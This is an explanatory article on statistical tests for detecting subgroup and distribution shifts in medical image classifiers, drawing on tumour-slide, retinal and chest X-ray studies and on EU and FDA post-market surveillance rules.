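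The benchmark normally tests an OOD shift. Its creators trained classifiers on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from the other two. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, chosen because its patches looked the most distinctive. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely across ten training runs with the same settings (standard deviation 6.4 percentage points). When they moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

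### One classifier, five accuracies

A subgroup shift requires a validation population that includes every hospital. Koch and colleagues therefore put patches from all five hospitals into the training, validation and test sets, but used separate slides for the test set. They trained one tumour classifier on the combined training patches. The last column of the table shows the α/π limit from the retinal example for an outlier detector that flags 5% of all test patches.

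| Hospital | Share of test patches | Accuracy | Highest possible share of patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.926 | 42% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.830 | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.889 | 30% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.925 | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.759 | 16% |
| All | 100% | 0.860 | 5% |

A laboratory that relied on the overall accuracy would expect 140 errors per 1,000 patches. If all its slides came from hospital 4, it would get 241 errors, and an outlier detector would pass at least 84% of the patches. With slides only from hospital 0, it would get 74 errors, so this kind of shift can also make a classifier more accurate than expected.

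Accuracy did not follow the amount of data. Hospitals 3 and 4 supplied almost equal numbers of test patches, but one had nearly the highest accuracy and the other the lowest. These figures are less certain than the total of 100,500 test patches suggests. The test set holds about 22% of all patches, so each hospital's accuracy was probably measured on only two or three slides, and one difficult slide could lower it considerably.

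The 2022 and 2023 papers report a drop in classifier performance at different hospitals. In 2022, Koch and colleagues studied a shift towards hospital 3 because the classifier had performed worse there. In the 2023 results, accuracy is 0.925 at hospital 3 and drops at hospital 4. Counting the hospitals from 1 instead of 0 would not explain the difference, since the third hospital in the 2023 list has an accuracy of 0.889, still above average. The two papers divided the data into sets of the same sizes, but they may have used differently trained classifiers, and the WILDS results show that accuracy can vary a lot between training runs.

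### The domain-classifier test

If two sets of images come from the same distribution, no method can learn to tell them apart. The domain-classifier test trains a network to try, and reports a shift if the network succeeds on images it has not seen before. It has four steps:

1. Divide the images from each population into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a network on the training parts to give each image x an output f(x), which should be high for validation images and low for deployment images.
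3. Run the network on m test images from each population, and subtract the average outputs.
4. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce such a large difference.

With x₁ to xₘ as the validation images and y₁ to yₘ as the deployment images, the test statistic in step 3 is

t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yᵢ)

The output is a logit, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. Training requires only a record of which population each image came from. The test part must be separate from the training data because a network that has memorised its training images would give the two training parts different outputs even if both came from the same population.

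The network doesn't need to be very accurate. When all deployment patches come from hospital 4, it can't distinguish them from the 31% of validation patches that also come from there. Even an ideal network could therefore classify only about 85% of patches correctly, given equal numbers of validation and deployment patches. The test still works because the other 69% of validation patches raise the network's average output for the validation group.

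### A permutation test with eight patches

Suppose the network outputs 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5 for four validation patches, with an average of 1.0. For four deployment patches, it outputs 0.0, −1.0, −1.2 and −1.8, with an average of −1.0. The difference between the averages is t = 2.0.

Under the null hypothesis, the labels "validation" and "deployment" are arbitrary. Any four of the eight could equally well have carried the label "validation". There are 70 ways to choose four patches from eight, and the test calculates the difference for each of them. These are the four largest:

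| Outputs of the patches labelled "validation" | Difference |
|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.0 | 2.25 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 (the actual labels) | 2.00 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −1.0 | 1.75 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −1.2 | 1.65 |

Two of the 70 arrangements give a difference of at least 2.0. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. This is below 0.05, so the test detects a shift.

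That count includes only differences in the expected direction. Koch and colleagues (2024) specify a two-sided test, which also counts differences of −2.0 or less. Swapping the two groups reverses the sign of the difference, so two more arrangements count. The p-value becomes 4/70, or 0.057, and the test no longer detects a shift. With three patches on each side, there would be only 20 arrangements, and a two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.10.

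With 50 patches on each side, the number of arrangements has 30 digits, so software tries only a random sample of them. The software library Renate, which includes a kernel test, uses 1,000 by default. A permutation test requires no assumption about how the outputs are distributed, and it works for any statistic that can be recalculated after shuffling the labels.

### The kernel test

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. The kernel test checks whether images from the same population resemble each other more than they resemble images from the other population. For two validation images and two deployment images, it calculates

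H = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(y₁, x₂)

Suppose the two validation patches have a similarity of 0.4, and the two deployment patches have a similarity of 0.8 because they share one hospital's stain. Each comparison between a validation patch and a deployment patch gives 0.3. Then H = 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. If all four patches came from the same distribution, H would be zero on average.

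For m images from each population, the test averages H over all pairs of positions i and j:

(1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ Hᵢⱼ, for i ≠ j

The result estimates the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions. The MMD itself has a definition much like the domain-classifier statistic:

MMD(P, Q) = sup over h of (average of h(x) under P − average of h(y) under Q)

Here h is any function of limited size from a family defined by the kernel, and "sup" means the largest difference that these functions can reach or approach. The domain-classifier test trains one function to separate the populations, while the MMD covers the whole family. For some kernels, called characteristic, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

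Any characteristic kernel would eventually reveal any shift given unlimited images, but with only 50 or 100, the choice of kernel matters a great deal. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become more different. But two patches from the same hospital have their cells in different places, so their raw pixels are quite different.

Koch and colleagues therefore used a learned kernel, following work by Liu and others from 2020. A small network with four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, turns each patch x into a list of 128 features, φ(x). The kernel combines a Gaussian comparison of features, gₐ, with a Gaussian comparison of pixels, g_b:

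k(x, y) = [(1 − δ) gₐ(φ(x), φ(y)) + δ] g_b(x, y)

If two patches have identical features, the expression in square brackets equals 1. If their features have nothing in common, it equals δ, a number between 0 and 1, so some similarity remains.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the estimated MMD between the training images from the two populations. Like the domain classifier, the network must therefore see deployment images in advance. The test then calculates the MMD on separate images and obtains a p-value by permutation. The helper functions in Renate calculate the similarity of every pair once, store the values in a table, and shuffle only the labels. With 500 images from each population, this avoids recalculating about half a million similarities for every shuffle.

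Liu's original method maximised the MMD but also took into account how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, because a large distance is of little use if it is very noisy. Koch and colleagues did not account for this variability because they had found no benefit from doing so in 2022.

Learning a kernel uses up images that could otherwise have gone into the comparison. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) avoids this by combining the results of many ready-made kernels. It also keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level in small samples. Earlier methods chose the kernel using equal numbers of images from each group, which wastes data when a hospital has thousands of validation images but only a few dozen new ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) derives the formulas needed to choose a kernel for samples of different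 sizes.

### The output test

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton studied the third kind of test in *Failing Loudly* (2018), aiming to detect shifts from as few examples as possible. The test needs no new network because it uses the predicted probabilities of the classifier the hospital is monitoring.

For each class, the test compares the distribution of predicted probabilities in the two samples. Let F_X(v) be the share of validation images with a predicted probability of at most v, and F_Y(v) the same share for deployment images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

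t = max over v of |F_X(v) − F_Y(v)|

For example, 45% of validation patches might have a tumour probability of 0.2 or less, compared with 30% of deployment patches. If no other value of v gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.15. A standard formula converts it into a p-value, so the test needs no permutations.

A classifier with C classes requires C of these comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by reporting a shift only if at least one p-value is α/C or lower. For the ten digits in MNIST, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

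The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap. If a tumour classifier returns one probability for "tumour" and another for "normal", the two always add up to 1, so the gap is the same in both comparisons. The correction still halves the threshold to 0.025, although there is only one real comparison. The gap needed for an alarm then rises from about 0.19 to 0.21 for two samples of 100 patches, and from 0.086 to 0.094 for two samples of 500. A true gap of 0.15 would therefore usually be missed with 100 patches but not with 500. Koch and colleagues give the correction as one reason why the output test performed worse than the others.

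The table compares what the tests need.

| Test | Images for training | Diagnoses for training | Images for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-classifier test | Validation and deployment | None | Validation and deployment |
| Kernel test | Validation and deployment | None | Validation and deployment |
| Output test | Validation only | For validation images | Validation and deployment |

The output test is the easiest to set up, since the developers have already trained the classifier. But it can detect only shifts that change the overall distribution of predictions, and even a large drop in accuracy may not change it much. The classifier gets 24% of hospital 4's patches wrong. Suppose half of the hospital's patches contain tumour. If the errors are split evenly between missed tumours and false alarms, the classifier still labels 50% of patches as tumour, and the output test has to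 rely on changes in confidence. If all the errors are missed tumours, the share labelled as tumour falls to 26%, which is much easier to detect.

### How a hospital's share weakens the signal

A subgroup that is common in validation also weakens group tests, though much less than it limits outlier detectors. If R is the distribution of patches from the other four hospitals, the mixture formula for the validation population gives

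P − Q = (1 − π)(R − Q)

For a fixed domain classifier or kernel, all three tests measure differences between P and Q that shrink in the same proportion. Hospital 4 supplied 31% of patches (π = 0.31), so the difference in average outputs, the MMD and the largest gap between predicted probabilities are each 69% of what they would be if the hospital had been missing from the validation population. For hospital 1, which supplied only 8% of patches, the figure is 92%.

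The number of images needed grows roughly with the square of this reduction, so a comparison involving hospital 4 would need about twice as many patches (1/0.69² ≈ 2.1) as one in which the hospital was new. Collecting that many is usually feasible.

### Results by sample size

In the 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues evaluated the kernel and output tests but not the domain-classifier test. They made hospital 3 more common in the deployment population by factors of 5, 10 and 100, and used a factor of 1 as the no-shift comparison. Hospital 3 supplied 32% of the test patches in 2023, so its share could not become five times as large. If the factors are sampling weights, they raise the share to about 70%, 83% and 98%. At 70%, the difference between the populations is a little over half of what it would be if every patch came from hospital 3. The researchers trained a separate kernel for each shift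 and concluded that the kernel test could detect subgroup shifts reliably.

The 2023 paper added the domain-classifier test and studied complete shifts, in which all deployment patches come from one hospital. Koch and colleagues compared the three tests at sample sizes from 10 to 500:

- The domain-classifier test detected the shift to each of the five hospitals very reliably.
- The kernel test performed well from about 50 patches.
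- The output test had considerably lower power, and its detection rate varied more from hospital to hospital.

The domain classifier succeeded even though the colours in its training images were randomly distorted. The researchers had used the same distortions for the tumour classifier, where they discourage the network from relying on the exact tint of the stain. Either the colour differences between hospitals were larger than the distortions, or the domain classifier also used other features, such as texture or sharpness.

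All three tests had false alarm rates consistent with the chosen 5%. In their digit experiment, the researchers estimated each rate from only 100 repetitions. This is a rough check, because a test with a true rate of 5% would typically raise between one and nine false alarms in 100 repetitions.

### Why the preference for kernel tests changed

Koch and colleagues left the domain-classifier test out of their first paper because Liu and others had found it weaker than learned kernels on simpler data. Their own 2023 results contradicted that finding. They suspect this is because training a network to sort images into two groups is one of the most common tasks in machine learning, so researchers know which designs and settings work well. Maximising the MMD between two small batches of images is much less common and may need more experimentation before it works reliably.

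The domain-classifier test also had an advantage in the comparison on tissue patches because it used ResNet-50, a large standard network with 50 layers, while the kernel test used the small four-layer network from Liu's work. Some of the gap may therefore come from the networks rather than the statistics. The later experiments on retinal images partly address this question. The tissue results don't establish that kernel tests are inherently weaker, because they compare only two ready-made tests.

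### What "50 patches" leaves out

When a detection rate is given for 50 patches, that number includes only the images in the final comparison. The domain-classifier and kernel tests had first learned from a training set of 284,219 patches, or about 57,000 per hospital on average. The *Detectron Workshop Presentation*, from the team behind a later test for harmful shifts, describes both methods as poorly suited to small samples. A laboratory with only 50 patches from a new client could not repeat the 2023 results, because it would have none left for training.

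However, one slide yields about 9,000 patches, so 57,000 patches correspond to only six or seven slides. Slides from different patients are scarcer than patches. Staining also varies between slides from the same hospital, and a permutation test that shuffles individual patches doesn't account for this variation. If 500 new patches all come from two slides, the test may report a shift because those slides are unusually dark, even though the mix of hospitals has not changed.

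This problem would not show up in the measured false alarm rates, because both samples came from the same pool of test patches and each slide was about equally common in both. In practice, the new patches would come from slides that are not in the validation data. A laboratory could instead shuffle whole slides, keeping all the patches from a slide together. But four validation slides and four new ones would then count as eight observations, however many thousands of patches they contain, and there would again be only 70 arrangements.

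## Retinal screening in California: which subgroup shifts are hard to see

The tumour patches came from only 50 slides, and each hospital's slides had their own tint. In 2024, Koch and colleagues compared the same three group tests on retinal photographs of 31,805 patients. The dataset also recorded image quality, sex, ethnicity and other eye diseases, so they could simulate subgroup shifts that differ in the subgroup's share of the validation population and in how clearly the subgroup shows in a photograph.

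### The photographs and the classifier

The photographs came from several hospitals in California, through a company called EyePACS. The full collection held 186,266 images. The researchers kept those that human assessors had rated at least adequate for interpretation and that came with a disease grade and the patient's sex and ethnicity. That left 130,486 images, and they set aside 26,150 of these for testing.

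They trained a ResNet-50 classifier to grade diabetic retinopathy in each photograph from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most advanced). Grades 2 and above count as referable, meaning serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. The table shows how well the classifier separated referable from non-referable photographs.

| Subgroup | Share of test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
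| All | 100% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Women | 60% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Men | 40% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Latin American | 70% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| White | 11% | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| African descent | 8% | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Indian | 5% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Native American | 1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Excellent quality | 19% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
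| Good quality | 41% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Adequate quality | 40% | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Other eye disease | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| No other eye disease | 90% | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The test set contains 3,707 referable images, and at a sensitivity of 0.66 the classifier missed about 1,260 of them. Koch and colleagues built the model to study shifts and state that it would not be suitable for deployment without recalibration. A lower cut-off would detect more disease in every subgroup but could narrow or widen the gaps between subgroups, so the table does not show how a commercial product would perform on these patients.

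The lowest sensitivity, 0.50 for Native American patients, comes from a test set of 261 images. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 45 of them showed referable disease. With so few, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. The uncertainty is even larger because the dataset has about four images per patient, and images of the same patient tend to be all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly.

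The differences between ethnic groups don't depend on that one figure. By the same calculation, the sensitivity of 0.54 for White patients comes from roughly 200 to 330 referable images, and the 0.79 for Indian patients from roughly 360 to 500. Part of that gap may reflect disease stage rather than ethnicity itself. About a third of the images from Indian patients showed referable retinopathy, compared with about a tenth of those from White patients, and a group with more disease may also have more advanced cases.

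A classifier can have high accuracy and low sensitivity for the same subgroup. This classifier had one of its two highest accuracies and its second-lowest sensitivity for White patients, because so few of them had referable disease that missing nearly half of those cases hardly lowered accuracy. At a clinic with only White patients, its accuracy would be slightly higher than in validation, but it would miss 460 of every 1,000 referable cases instead of 340.

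### Two shifts in image quality

For each subgroup shift, Koch and colleagues kept the full mix of images as the validation population and used only one subgroup as the deployment population. They also simulated an OOD shift, using 7,767 photographs that the assessors had judged too poor to interpret. The shift to merely adequate images also lowered quality, but adequate images made up 40% of the validation population, which contained none of the uninterpretable ones.

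All three tests detected the unreadable images every time. The domain-classifier test needed only 100 training images and about 50 comparison images from each population. The output test also needed about 50 comparison images, and the kernel test needed about 200.

The shift to adequate images took more data to detect. With 500 training images and 500 comparison images from each population, the domain-classifier test detected it in every trial. With only 50 comparison images, the test detected the shift in 47% of trials, even after training on 1,000 images from each population.

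Part of this difference comes from overlap. Because 40% of the validation images are already of adequate quality, the square rule from the tumour slides implies that the test needs about 2.8 times as many images as it would if adequate images were new. The rest presumably arises because an unreadable image differs greatly from a readable one, while the line between "good" and "adequate" is a matter of judgement. This makes the comparison less clean than the one with handwritten 5s, where the same images were new in one experiment and familiar in the other.

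The unreadable photographs were out-of-distribution only because the researchers' inclusion rule excluded them. If all 7,767 had been kept, they would have made up 5.6% of the validation population, and an outlier detector with a 5% false alarm rate could still have flagged up to 89% of them. The same detector could have flagged at most 12% of the adequate images.

### Detection rates by sample size

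The next table shows how often the domain-classifier test detected each subgroup shift after training on 1,000 images from each population. The columns give the number of comparison images from each population.

| Deployment population | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye disease only | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group only | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
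| Adequate quality only | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Women only | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The shift toward images with other eye diseases, such as cataract and glaucoma, was the easiest to detect, and with 100 comparison images the output test did as well as the domain-classifier test. The published figures imply that between 40% and 50% of the images with another eye disease showed referable retinopathy, compared with about 10% of the others. The retinopathy classifier would therefore call roughly 40% of these images referable, against 11% in validation. This difference may explain why the shift was easy to detect, and a clinic would notice it just by counting positive results.

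The ethnicity row starts higher than any other row but never reaches 1.00 because it combines several groups. Koch and colleagues tested shifts to Latin American, White, African and Asian patients. If the row is the average of these four and three of them had reached 1.00 with 500 comparison images, the rate for the fourth would be 0.72. The fourth was almost certainly the Latin American group, since the test needed 2,000 training images to detect that shift nearly every time. It detected the shift to White patients every time with 100 training images, and the shifts to African and Asian patients with 500.

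Indian and Native American patients, who had the highest and lowest sensitivities, were not among the four.

When the images came only from women, the test's detection rate never rose clearly above the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Adding more comparison images made no difference, because the network had not learned any features that the test could use to compare them.

### Why a shift to women took 30,000 training images

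Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and a network can learn to do so only from a faint cue. With 30,000 training images from each population and 500 comparison images, the domain-classifier test detected the shift to women in 79% of trials. The other two tests did not detect it reliably with any amount of training data.

A year earlier, Koch and colleagues had used the entire training set of 78,126 images, 46,684 of them from women. The detection rate for the shift in patient sex was 0.78 with 100 comparison images and 1.00 with 500. When they shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across, the rate with 100 comparison images fell to 0.08. The rate for the shift to adequate quality barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.99. The cues to a patient's sex must therefore lie in fine detail that the smaller images lack.

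Overlap between the two populations makes a faint cue even harder to learn, because 60% of the validation images also show women's eyes. Given equal numbers of images from each population, a network that recognised sex perfectly would still sort only 70% of them correctly. If it recognised sex 60% of the time, as it might early in training, it would sort 54% correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so it would have little signal to learn from.

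A manufacturer would rarely have enough data. A screening programme that takes 200 photographs a day needs five days to collect the 1,000 images required to detect the quality shift. It would need about five months of daily operation to collect the 30,500 required for the shift to women, and the test would still miss that shift one time in five. Both periods would be longer in practice because 500 consecutive photographs from a clinic may show only about 125 patients, whereas random draws from the large test set mostly pick different patients.

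### Common subgroups and faint ones

A subgroup shift can be hard to detect because the subgroup was already common in validation or because its images look like the rest. In the table, the third column gives the α/π limit for a detector that flags 5% of validation images. The fourth column shows how many times more images a group test needs than if the subgroup had been missing from validation. The last column gives the number of training images the domain-classifier test used from each population, and its detection rate for 500 comparison images.

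| Deployment population | Share of validation | Highest possible share flagged | Extra images due to overlap | Training images (detection rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 70% | 7% | 11 times | 2,000 (close to 1.00) |
| Women | 60% | 8% | 6 times | 30,000 (0.79) |
| Adequate quality | 40% | 12% | 2.8 times | 500 (1.00) |
| White | 11% | 44% | 1.3 times | 100 (1.00) |
| Other eye disease | 10% | 51% | 1.2 times | 500 (1.00) |
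| African descent | 8% | 66% | 1.2 times | 500 (1.00) |
| Asian | 5% | no limit | 1.1 times | 500 (1.00) |

Overlap explains the Latin American result well. Detecting a shift to Latin American patients should take about ten times as many images as detecting a shift to Asian patients, and the test did need several times more training data. Koch and colleagues similarly suggest that a shift to a rare subgroup resembles an out-of-distribution shift.

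Overlap cannot explain the result for women. They were a smaller share of the validation population than Latin American patients, yet the test needed 15 times as much training data for women and still did worse. Difficulty doesn't follow size among the three small ethnic groups either. White patients were the largest of these groups but needed the fewest training images, perhaps because the back of their eyes tends to be paler, although the study did not examine this.

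The limit on flags does not depend on how visible the subgroup is. Even if every camera printed the patient's sex in the corner of the photograph, an outlier detector with a 5% false alarm rate could flag at most 8% of the women's images, although a group test would easily detect the shift.

These limits are upper bounds, and Koch and colleagues did not run an outlier detector on the photographs to see how close it would come to them.

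The researchers also simulated partial shifts, in which low-quality images were 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the deployment sample as other images. If "low-quality" means images rated "adequate", a factor of 5 raises their share from 40% to 77%. In the 2023 experiments, the domain-classifier test reliably detected even the factor-of-5 shift when it had the full training set. The kernel and output tests lost more of their power.

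### Whether the network or the statistic matters more

On the tumour patches, the domain-classifier test used a much larger network than the kernel test, but in the retinal study both used a ResNet-50. The kernel test needed small images because comparing every pair of full-size photographs takes too much memory, so Koch and colleagues also ran the domain-classifier test at the same reduced size. At this size, with 500 comparison images, the domain-classifier test detected the shift to adequate-quality images 98% of the time, and the kernel test detected it 42% of the time.

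The network still matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced the ResNet-50 in the domain-classifier test with four convolutional layers, its detection rate for full-size images fell from 1.00 to 0.18. A manufacturer that paired the better test with a weak network would do worse than one that paired the kernel test with a strong network.

The results for ethnicity are less clear. In the published table, the kernel test has a rate of 1.00 with 500 comparison images, higher than the domain-classifier test's 0.93. But according to the text, the kernel test could not detect the shift to Latin American patients, and an average that included this failure would be below 1.00.

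### The hardest shifts to detect did the least damage

The classifier's sensitivity was 0.66 overall, and it was the same for women, Latin American patients and images of adequate quality. The large differences were all in smaller subgroups, such as White patients (0.54) and patients with another eye disease (0.82). This is partly because a subgroup that makes up a large share of the validation population can't differ as much from the overall figure, which also limited how far sensitivity could fall in the camera example.

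Missing a shift toward women would therefore matter little with this classifier. Another classifier might perform differently by sex, but clinics record sex, so counting patients would reveal the shift long before any test on images could. Comparing images is more useful for detecting changes in image quality and other eye diseases, which Koch and colleagues argue that developers and clinics may not routinely assess. A clinic whose photographs were all of only adequate quality would see about 80 errors per 1,000 images instead of 60, possibly without any change in its patient records.

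### What a manufacturer would do with an alarm

In Europe, manufacturers are responsible for monitoring their devices after sale. The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires a post-market surveillance system that gathers and analyses data on performance and safety throughout a device's lifetime. *System and plan*, a page from the Finnish medicines regulator Fimea, adds that manufacturers must collect these data proactively, not only in response to incident reports and complaints.

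Koch and colleagues describe how a group test would fit into this system. The manufacturer collects images that its tool has processed, subject to data protection rules, and periodically compares them with the validation images. An alarm sets off a procedure from the manufacturer's surveillance plan:

1. Staff look for the cause, such as a change in patients or in equipment.
2. They ask whether clinics are still using the tool as intended and whether its performance could have dropped, and they update the benefit-risk analysis.
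3. If the tool needs corrective action, they take it and inform the national authorities and, where applicable, the notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for certification.
4. They document the shift and the outcome of the investigation, whether or not they took action.

The test doesn't identify the cause. Suppose it raises an alarm about a programme whose photographs are nearly all of adequate quality. Staff would probably check sex and ethnicity first and find nothing. They might then ask an expert to grade a few hundred photographs, and discover the change in quality. In validation, the tool had lower accuracy on adequate images but the same sensitivity, so the manufacturer might leave the tool unchanged and help the clinic take better pictures. If the cause had been a rise in White patients, the expected sensitivity would be 0.54, and the benefit-risk analysis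 could have a different result.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), proposes making the second step a separate formal test. The first test checks whether the population has changed. If it has, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance on clinical grounds. The second test usually needs confirmed diagnoses from the new clinic, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

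The regulation requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. A statistical alarm is not in itself an incident. Manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents, but this depends on someone noticing them, and a patient may not find out for years that the tool missed their retinopathy.

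As adopted in 2017, the surveillance articles don't require manufacturers to compare deployment data with validation data. The closest requirement is in the periodic safety report, where manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must estimate the size "and other characteristics" of the population using the device. They update this report at least every one or two years, depending on the risk class. A manufacturer could meet the requirement to describe the population with figures on age and sex, and miss a change in image quality.

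### The rules in late 2026

The Medical Device Regulation remains in force, and the European Union's current consolidated text is dated 19 July 2026. An advisory group of the European Commission published guidance on post-market surveillance in December 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). The Commission proposed a reform of the device rules the same month. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, described the proposal as still under debate in September 2026.

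Medical devices that contain AI must also comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets its own monitoring duties for high-risk systems. After MedTech Europe, an industry association, asked for more time, legislators postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices from August 2026 to August 2028. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For now, the device rules are the main source of monitoring duties in Europe.

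In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it among the documents it most wants to finalise in the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

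Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said developers should validate AI in the population they intend it for, according to MedTech Dive. A broad Californian sample could satisfy that for a tool meant for all people with diabetes, but a clinic that treats only one part of that population would still face a subgroup shift.

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of them. Babic and colleagues argue that poor performance in a new population doesn't fit the FDA's category of "malfunction", since the device works as designed. None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, so nobody could have used them to find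 a clinic whose patients differed from the patients used to validate the device.

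## Patient sex and scanner type in chest X-rays and mammograms: what the classifier does not represent

The output test, which uses only the monitored classifier's predictions, did worse than the kernel test on the tumour patches but better on some of the retinal shifts. Experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs suggest that this is because the predictions respond strongly when a disease becomes more common, but may hardly respond to a change in patient sex or scanner. The researchers also used this difference to identify which kind of shift had occurred, without any diagnoses from the new hospital.

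### The images and the simulated shifts

The chest X-rays came from two collections. RSNA Pneumonia is part of the NIH dataset that expert radiologists relabelled for signs of pneumonia. PadChest is a larger Spanish collection that records whether a Philips or Imaging scanner produced each image. The mammograms came from EMBED, an American collection in which each exam has four images, two of each breast. The fourth dataset combined retinal photographs from the United States, India and France, some from high-quality cameras and some from phones.

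The researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier for each dataset. The X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia, the mammogram classifier sorted images into four classes of breast density, and the retinal classifier detected referable diabetic retinopathy. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which uses the same mammograms and retinal sources, lists six scanner models in EMBED, the mammogram dataset. It also reports 88,702 retinal photographs from the United States, 3,662 from India and 1,744 from France.

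Roschewitz and colleagues simulated each shift by drawing deployment images from the test set so that one attribute became more or less common. They compared these images with a random reference set from the validation data. All the simulated shifts are therefore subgroup shifts, including changes in prevalence, where the subgroup is the patients with the disease.

The table shows examples from the 2025 conference paper by Roschewitz and colleagues. The last column applies the reasoning from the camera example to a detector that flags 5% of validation images.

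| Images | Attribute | Share in validation | Share in deployment | Highest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest X-rays | Women | 51% | 25% | 7.7% |
| PadChest X-rays | Philips scanner | 42% | 25% | 6.5% |
| PadChest X-rays | Philips scanner | 42% | 75% | 8.9% |
| PadChest X-rays | Pneumonia | 4% | 20% | 21% |
| Mammograms | Most common scanner | 79% | 55% | 12% |
| Retinal photographs | Largest source | 87% | 65% | 17% |

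The researchers repeated each comparison 200 times. The reference set held 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams. Deployment samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, or from 50 to 250 exams for mammography. The kernel test kept each exam's four mammograms together when it shuffled the labels. This avoids the problem of related images described for the tumour slides.

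### Opposite results for sex and for pneumonia

Koch and colleagues trained their kernels and domain classifiers on deployment images. Roschewitz and colleagues left out the domain-classifier test because a hospital that monitors continuously would have to train a new network for every batch. For their kernel test, they used a ready-made encoder and reduced each image's features to 32 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then compared the two sets with a standard Gaussian kernel.

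The best encoders for patient sex and scanner were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels. Their training method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for copies of different images. The network therefore has to represent many characteristics that distinguish images, whether or not they matter for a diagnosis.

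In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 deployment images:

| Shift | Output test | Kernel test with self-supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia prevalence | 100% | 65% |
| Patient sex | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

Across the two X-ray collections, the output test detected fewer than 5% of shifts in patient sex, and false alarms alone would produce a rate of 5%. The kernel test with self-supervised features detected an average of 85% with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner shifts, while the kernel test detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

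The output test detected prevalence shifts better than every version of the kernel test. A pneumonia classifier's predictions change directly with the number of patients who have pneumonia. A general summary of the image probably gives less weight to a hazy patch in one lung.

Each test missed shifts that the other found, so the researchers combined them into one test. It reports a shift if either test does, with a Bonferroni correction for the extra comparison. On PadChest with 1,000 images, its average detection rate over the three shifts was close to 100%, compared with 88% for the kernel test and 60% for the output test. A reviewer objected that one of the single tests often did better on a particular shift. The researchers replied that they claimed only that the combined test had the best average, which is the relevant measure for a hospital that doesn't know which shift to expect.

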